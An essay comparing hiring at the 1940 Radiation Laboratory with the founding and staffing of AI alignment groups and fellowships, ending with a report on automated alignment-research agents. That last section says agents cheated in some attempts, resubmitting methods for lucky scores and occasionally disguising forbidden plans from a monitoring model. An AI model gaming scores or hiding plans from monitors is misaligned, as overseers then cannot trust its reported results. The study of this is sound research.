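Experiments on referrals follow people for days or weeks, so they cannot show whether founders influence hiring years later. The best evidence on that comes from start-ups. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies (SPEC) followed a group of them for eight years and recorded changes in their founding and senior management teams, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007).

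James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton used the SPEC data to study founders' ideas about how to manage people. They concluded that the approach managers imposed on a company had important effects on its later success. This kind of imprinting works through habits and rules, which can last even if everyone who started the company leaves.

Imprinting can also work through the choice of people. In *Founding the Future*, Beckman and Burton (2008) followed companies' top management teams from founding until the companies went public. The founders' earlier work, such as engineering, sales or finance, predicted the backgrounds of later executives, and the way they first divided up the company's functions predicted its later structure. Teams with narrow experience had trouble adding the expertise they lacked.

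That last finding resembles what happened at the Radiation Laboratory, where physicists kept the top posts and Frank Gaffney had to explain production to people like O'Neal. But founders are not assigned to companies at random. A company with a difficult technical product may start with engineers and keep hiring them because it needs them. Similarly, MIT may have kept hiring physicists because microwave engineers were scarce.

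The laboratory also differed from a start-up in ways that should have weakened its founders' influence. It grew very quickly, it could get help from the government, and the companies supplied much of the production skill it lacked. But DuBridge and Rabi stayed throughout, while start-ups often replace their founders.

### A model of a growing staff

A simple calculation illustrates how fast growth might dilute a founding group. Its numbers are not estimates for MIT.

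Suppose a staff doubles repeatedly and nobody leaves. Each person is either of the founders' type, say a cyclotron physicist, or not. A fraction r of the new hires has the same mix of types as the current staff, and the rest have the same mix as a wider pool of candidates. The founders' type makes up a share s of the staff and a share p of the pool.

Each doubling adds as many people as are already there. Among the newcomers, the share of the founders' type is rs + (1 − r)p. The new share for the whole staff is the average of the old staff and the newcomers, or (s + rs + (1 − r)p)/2. Subtracting p from this leaves (s − p)(1 + r)/2. Each doubling therefore multiplies the founders' lead over the pool by (1 + r)/2. If their share was c at the start, after k doublings it is

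p + (c − p)((1 + r)/2)^k.

This example uses c = 0.8, p = 0.2 and six doublings, which turn 20 people into 1,280, close to the laboratory's final number of scientists and engineers. The last column of the table differs only in assuming that the fraction r mirrors the original founders instead of the present staff, as it might if the founders kept control of hiring.

| r | Share after three doublings | Share after six doublings | Share after six doublings if the founders keep control |
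|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 64% | 74% |

When r is 0.5, the founders' type falls from four-fifths of the staff to less than a third. When r is 0.9, it keeps a clear majority, and the laboratory would have to grow past 200,000 people to halve the founders' lead over the pool. Small differences in r matter most when r is close to one. Starting with 30 founders instead of 20 changes little, giving shares of about 33 per cent when r is 0.5 and 66 per cent when r is 0.9.

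r is smaller than the share of people hired through a friend, because people also recommend friends from other fields, as Ray Herb did with Rollefson. Suppose 60 per cent of hires come through referrals, and half of those match the existing staff while the other half resemble the pool. Then r is 0.3, and after six doublings the founders' type makes up 25 per cent of the staff. A laboratory that hires mostly through friends can therefore still become quite varied if its staff have varied friends.

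The supply of people also limits r. If r were 0.9, the model laboratory would need about 820 cyclotron physicists, probably more than the whole country had. The supply is much larger if the type is "university physicist", so a high r is more believable. This may be why the Radiation Laboratory soon outgrew the cyclotron laboratories but was still run by physicists.

The founders' control over hiring makes a large difference in the middle of the table, raising their type's final share from 31 to 50 per cent when r is 0.5. MIT was probably between the two versions, because Wheeler Loomis ran personnel but later recruits also brought in their own colleagues.

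Historians could roughly estimate r for the laboratory from two staff lists from different years that included each person's previous field, if they could also work out how common each field was among the people the laboratory might have hired. A third list would help show whether newcomers resembled the founders or whoever was already on the staff when they arrived.

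## How AI alignment teams have been started and staffed

Some of the faults that AI alignment researchers study are easy to see in current systems. A chatbot may give up a correct answer because the user disagrees, which researchers call sycophancy, or it may exploit a loophole in a task to get a high score without doing the work. Other researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, test models for dangerous abilities, or design safeguards that would work even if a model were acting against its operators. Perhaps the hardest problem is how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check. "AI safety" is a broader term that also covers policy and governance.

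### Four beginnings

Anthropic, which develops AI models and studies their safety, started with people who had just left OpenAI, a rival developer. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reports that most of them left between December 2020 and January 2021, and that the company registered in California on 3 February. Andrew Jones, the founder of Cartograph.ai, was the only publicly listed employee who had not worked at OpenAI.

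Many of the people who left OpenAI for Anthropic cared about safety but had been doing other jobs. The group included Tom Brown, the lead engineer on the language model GPT-3, and Jack Clark, a policy director who had been a technology journalist. When outsiders later argued about who had left, none of the seven people who had been on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split was at Anthropic. The group already knew how to build a large language model, whereas hardly any of Lawrence's recruits had worked on radar.

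Anthropic's early job advertisement focused more on how its staff worked than on skills. The company wrote that they worked "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", and that it preferred this to working on smaller puzzles.

Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees by November 2025, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, according to *Anthropic* (Pasricha, 2025), an organization chart of its 64 most powerful people. The company had started with about a dozen people a little under five years before, so it grew at a similar pace to the Radiation Laboratory. All seven co-founders came from OpenAI, and the chart shows other OpenAI alumni in several departments. It does not show whether or how the other 1,900 or so employees were connected to these people.

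Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had a staff of ten in October 2021. Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito ran it. Thomas had published on condensed matter physics and quantum gravity as well as machine learning, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Shlegeris had spent several years doing outreach for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organization, so he already knew many potential recruits. One of the first researchers, Daniel Ziegler, came from OpenAI.

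Redwood's leaders wanted people who could run machine learning experiments and judge which ones would matter for much more capable systems. They were less particular about engineers and would consider someone who had learned to program well as a hobby, a background similar to that of James Lawson, the radio amateur at MIT. They were unsure what share of the technical staff needed to care about catastrophic risks from AI, and thought it might be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent.

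Redwood stayed small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts its technical staff at about ten. Thomas was chief executive for two years and now runs Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Redwood's leaders have already recorded some of their own history, whereas most of the MIT recruits were not asked how they had been hired until decades later. Shlegeris and Greenblatt talked for nearly four hours in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, and Shlegeris was glad to have a public record.

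METR, which measures what AI models can do, began as the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group that works mainly on theory, and became independent in 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. At OpenAI, she had tested code-writing models for misalignment before their release (METR, *Beth Barnes*), so she had done similar work inside a developer before METR did it from outside. It is unclear how many people she started with or how she chose them. By 2025 METR had about 31 technical staff.

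The British government had no such group of former colleagues to call on. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted former Google head Eric Schmidt as saying there was "no one in the government who could get it right", and said this had to change. In its next report, the taskforce said its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes its explanation that pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and that leading AI companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn.

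At the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that it had tripled the capacity of its research team in seven weeks. It said the team had 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI research, which suggests it wanted people who had already worked on the most advanced models. Its recruits included Jade Leung, an expert on safety protocols and governance, and Rumman Chowdhury, who evaluated the social harms of AI.

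The taskforce also got help from people it did not employ. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Paul Christiano, who co-founded ARC, and figures from national security. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists ARC's evaluations project and Redwood among the taskforce's partners, along with larger bodies such as the research organization RAND.

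AISI had over 30 technical researchers after nearly a year, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It then opened an office in San Francisco, partly to hire more people. Leung became its chief technology officer, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, published an essay on why he had joined and why other technical people should too.

| Organization | Start | First group | Earlier ties | What it looked for | Later size |
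|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Eleven from OpenAI, one from elsewhere | A shared employer | People willing to work as one team on a few large projects | Over 2,000 employees in November 2025 |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Ten by October 2021 | Alignment circles, OpenAI | People who could run experiments and judge their relevance | About ten technical staff in 2025 |
| METR | 2023, from ARC | Unclear | Founder had worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist | Unclear | About 31 technical staff in 2025 |
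| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Unclear | Advisers and partners from alignment groups | Experience of frontier AI research | About 50 technical staff in 2025 |

Christiano had ties to most of these circles. He had worked at OpenAI before co-founding ARC, sat on Redwood's board in 2021, advised the British taskforce, and later joined the American government's AI safety institute. He was as well placed to match recruits with organizations as Lawrence had been in 1940, but how many people he recommended is unknown. None of these organizations depended on him as completely as the founders of the Radiation Laboratory depended on Lawrence.

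### Fellowships, references and work tests

The field is still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 100. The estimates omit people who work on safety part-time, and they are based on team web pages, LinkedIn profiles, published research and a good deal of guesswork. For example, the analysis counts 30 technical staff at Google DeepMind, but a reader objected that there were more than 40.

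Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the latest total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. Even if there were really 1,200 technical staff, they would only about equal the Radiation Laboratory's scientific staff at the end of the war.

Many newcomers now enter through fellowships, short periods of paid research under a mentor. MATS, one of the best known, offered ten weeks in autumn 2026 with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing (MATS, 2026). Its mentors included researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood. Anthropic, OpenAI and Constellation also run fellowships. Perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, three or four times the number of technical staff counted the year before. Employers will not have room for all of them, and they complain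 more about a shortage of experienced people who could supervise beginners than about a shortage of beginners.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and about 120 received offers. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest on written criteria. The best 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them and made the final choice. In the main technical track, research skill counted for half of the score, technical skill for 35 per cent and personal skills for 15 per cent.

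MATS multiplied an applicant's mark for research skill by 0.6 if their experience was distant from the work they applied for, so an applicant from a distant field with otherwise perfect marks would score 80 out of 100. Under the same rule, a cyclotron physicist applying to build radar in 1940 might well have lost those 20 points.

Each applicant could name up to two referees, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. An unsigned analysis of the process by MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organizations predicted selection better than any other kind. They also had a modest connection with mentors' later ratings, but most of it disappeared once the analysis took account of the rest of the application. MATS nevertheless recommended pointing these references out to the people making the final choice. This would help applicants who already knew someone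 in the field, without doing much to identify better researchers. (On oDesk, by contrast, a referral did carry information that a profile lacked.)

A standard test of programming ability had a similar weakness. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that, in three earlier cohorts, an applicant who was admitted had a 70 to 78 per cent chance of scoring higher than one who was not. But among those admitted, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were close to zero, at −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

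MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most weak programmers had already been turned away, and a test can screen out people who would fail even if it is useless for ranking those who remain. The three cohorts also had only 57, 70 and 71 fellows with ratings, too few to rule out a modest correlation.

Mentors' ratings were hard to predict from the applications. All the information in them together explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation, depending on the cohort, and some of that was probably chance because the samples were small. MATS thought it could identify applicants likely to struggle but considered ranking the top fifth largely guesswork. Lawrence already knew more about McMillan and Alvarez than an application form could have told him.

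An open competition also takes up a lot of applicants' time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one unsuccessful applicant's record of applying to MATS. The applicant spent four hours on the general application, thirteen on applications to particular mentors, two on the programming test and three on a work test, which is a sample task like those in the job. If 600 finalists each spent 22 hours, that would total about seven working years, most of it spent on unsuccessful applications.

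Some employers take part in the selection directly. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of the MATS research groups and set its applicants a five-hour engineering task, according to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*. MATS's own score had almost no correlation with the task results, though only applicants who already had high MATS scores took the task.

MATS also asked its alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A fellowship evidently gives people some of the contacts that Lawrence's recruits had acquired by building cyclotrons. But the respondents were mostly people who had done well. Around 30 per cent of alumni have also said they would have taken part without a stipend, and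 people that keen might have entered the field without MATS.

### The dispute over insularity

Critics inside and outside AI alignment say that people in the field hire those who think like them. Part of the MATS application supports this criticism. Applicants rank the risks from AI, and MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matches a reference order. MATS considers this an effective screen that takes little effort. But it screens for whether mentors will want an applicant, and mentors who share the reference order can be expected to prefer people who agree with it. Applicants who disagree score lower, whether they are confused or have noticed something the mentors missed.

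Critics similarly faulted Redwood in its early years for recruiting almost entirely from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and for having few senior machine learning researchers. The most experienced had spent four years at OpenAI. Redwood's leaders thought that much of the research they wanted did not need the most eminent people in machine learning. That was a reasonable view in 2021, but a staff with little experience elsewhere would have had trouble noticing if it was wrong.

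This kind of hiring excludes some experienced people as well as beginners. Organizations looking for a head of operations, for example, want somebody experienced who also understands and cares about AI safety. They mostly find people who are committed but inexperienced, or the reverse. A senior manager from another industry has few ways to learn about AI safety, because most fellowships select for research skill. By contrast, Alvarez's friends in small colleges had the training and lacked only an acquaintance at MIT.

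A more serious criticism concerns independence. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and researchers at AI developers mentor fellows whom outside evaluators may later hire. Redwood's board once included a joint head of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and Open Philanthropy staff rented space in an office that Redwood ran. An evaluator may therefore have to criticize a former colleague, a possible future employer, or a friend of their funder, though none of this proves that anyone softened a finding or approved a weak grant. Karl Compton's roles at both MIT and the NDRC also created a conflict of interest, but anyone could check whether the radar worked.

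Defenders of close networks reply that agreement on the basics saves a lot of time, because a team that has to argue every week about whether advanced AI is dangerous will not do much research. Redwood's leaders believed an organization devoted to alignment could more easily stay focused on the most important problems. They had also seen funders try, with little success, to interest academics in these problems. In their experience, people usually did useful alignment research only after thinking about the risks for a long time and discussing them with others who had done the same.

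Trust also matters for access to unreleased models. Within about eight months of starting work, AISI had begun testing advanced models before their release. A company takes a risk when it hands over an unreleased model, and would probably rather give it to people it has some reason to believe are discreet. Compton, Bush and Conant used personal acquaintance in much the same way when they cleared the first recruits for secret work.

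But a developer's trust that an evaluator will keep secrets is different from the public's trust that he will report bad news. Contracts and security clearances can give developers that assurance without friendship. Close ties are therefore easier to defend in a research team that needs to start quickly than in a body that judges other people's models. The British institute's mix of alignment researchers, national security advisers and outside partners may be a sensible compromise, though its partners included groups from the same network.

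### How the comparison with 1940 holds up

A reply to readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compares AI safety with the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and the particle physics laboratory CERN to argue that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. The Radiation Laboratory would have fitted that argument well, but nobody in the discussion proposed it, or any other wartime laboratory, as a model for recruiting.

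| Question | Radiation Laboratory, 1940 | Alignment teams, 2021 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the pool? | 6,800 physicists, few of whom had built accelerators | A few hundred alignment researchers within a very large AI workforce |
| Did others have the skill? | Engineers knew radio, but few people knew ten-centimetre waves | Many people know machine learning, but few have worked on alignment |
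| How soon did results come? | First echoes within eight weeks | Hours for some present faults, unknown for future systems |
| Who vouched for recruits? | Lawrence, Compton, then other recruits | Former colleagues and mentors, alongside tests |
| Who else wanted them? | Universities, and later other war laboratories | AI companies, start-ups, governments and other alignment groups |
| Did they go home? | Most expected to return to a university | Many have no outside post to return to |

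Few people were available to recruit when the first of these teams started. In 2021 perhaps 100 people worked on alignment out of concern about catastrophic risk, and Redwood's leaders guessed that 30 to 100 more would do so if suitable organizations existed. A founder could have met a large share of them, which was a stronger reason to recruit through friends then than it is in 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States since 2010. This count doesn't measure how many people can do the work, and some employers will have advertised the same job more than once, but many more people must be able to run a machine learning experiment than have ever met an alignment researcher.

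Whether those people have the right skill depends on the job. In 1940 neither radio engineers nor cyclotron builders had much of an advantage in working at ten-centimetre wavelengths. A machine learning engineer today can contribute to many alignment projects right away, but may have more trouble choosing one, since nobody has yet shown which kinds of present research will help with much more capable systems. Alignment teams therefore have some reason to prefer people who have thought about the problem for years, but the choice of project is also where a network's shared opinions are most likely to mislead it.

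At MIT, the rooftop tests and the comparison with a British set soon exposed mistakes. They also tested Lawrence's choices, and he could not influence the results. Some alignment work is just as easy to check. A researcher can train a small model overnight and measure whether it still flatters its users. But no one can yet test whether a method will keep a far more capable system honest, so an alignment founder often has to rely on the opinions of people much like those she hired. Her team could pursue a bad idea for years while its members, its funder and its friends elsewhere all praised the work.

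Recruits in 1940 needed one well-placed person to vouch for them. Applicants to an alignment fellowship today also have tests, written applications and several mentors to choose from, so a stranger has a better chance than in 1940. But there is no sign that Anthropic's founders held an open competition for the first dozen places on the founding team, and they had little need for one because they had already worked together at OpenAI.

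Competition for staff is much fiercer now. Lawrence mainly had to persuade universities to lend him people, whereas alignment teams compete with the companies whose models they study. Even those companies lose people quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left Anthropic after five months to join a start-up led by Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive. The start-up had also recruited from Google DeepMind. A personal tie that brings someone to a team may not keep him there if other former colleagues are starting something new.

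When the Radiation Laboratory closed, its staff dispersed to places where other people would judge their work, though not all of them returned to their old universities. Alignment researchers are more likely to stay in their field. About 80 per cent of MATS fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and about 10 per cent founded organizations. They may move from a developer to an evaluator and then to a government institute while remaining among the same group of people. Temporary exchanges could widen that group a little. AISI's agreement with its Canadian counterpart provides for secondments, but only between two institutes of the same kind.

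### Researchers who are not people

Some alignment work may soon need fewer people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising research directions than researchers. Their AI agents did better than human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small models from other developers. The faults included sycophancy, deception and giving in to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

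Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After a separate monitor checked the program for cheating, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour. Before trying again, the agent could see how the other agents' methods had scored.

On each test, a method was scored by the percentage of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests. That mean is zero if any score is zero, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero overall, while one that closed 40 per cent on all three would score 40 per cent. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge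 or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent.

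Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it. The scoring made it especially hard to succeed in a single attempt. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, whereas an agent whose idea failed could find out why and try another. A fairer comparison would have given the humans the same computers and 48 hours.

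The experiment shows how cheap repeated attempts have become. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. If this works outside the experiment, alignment teams will need fewer people to try variations on known methods, which is a common first job for a new fellow, but they will still need people to decide which faults matter and to build reliable tests for them.

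Human guidance on where to start made little difference. Chen and colleagues began 30 runs with one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same survey of published research, so they drew on human ideas either way.

The agents also drew on a narrow range of ideas. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on one well-known paper. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual proposals, the agents produced ideas that a language model rated as more original than the humans'. In a further test with simulated conversations, the unusual method did much better on power seeking and worse on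 sycophancy. A laboratory that replaced a close circle of researchers with many copies of one model might therefore end up with a narrower range of ideas, unless it deliberately asked for different ones.

An alignment team would also have to decide whom to trust. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 monitored the agents' work, and Chen did the research as an Anthropic fellow. The researchers have published their code and tests, so people unconnected to Anthropic can repeat the main experiments.

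The result closest to a developer's own work is harder for outsiders to check. Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepare training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the early version's score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

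The blog version of the study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate, because the agents could work only on faults that somebody already knew how to measure. For problems such as supervising a system whose work people cannot check, they had no comparable score to improve. A team working on such problems would still have to pick its researchers largely by asking people who know them.
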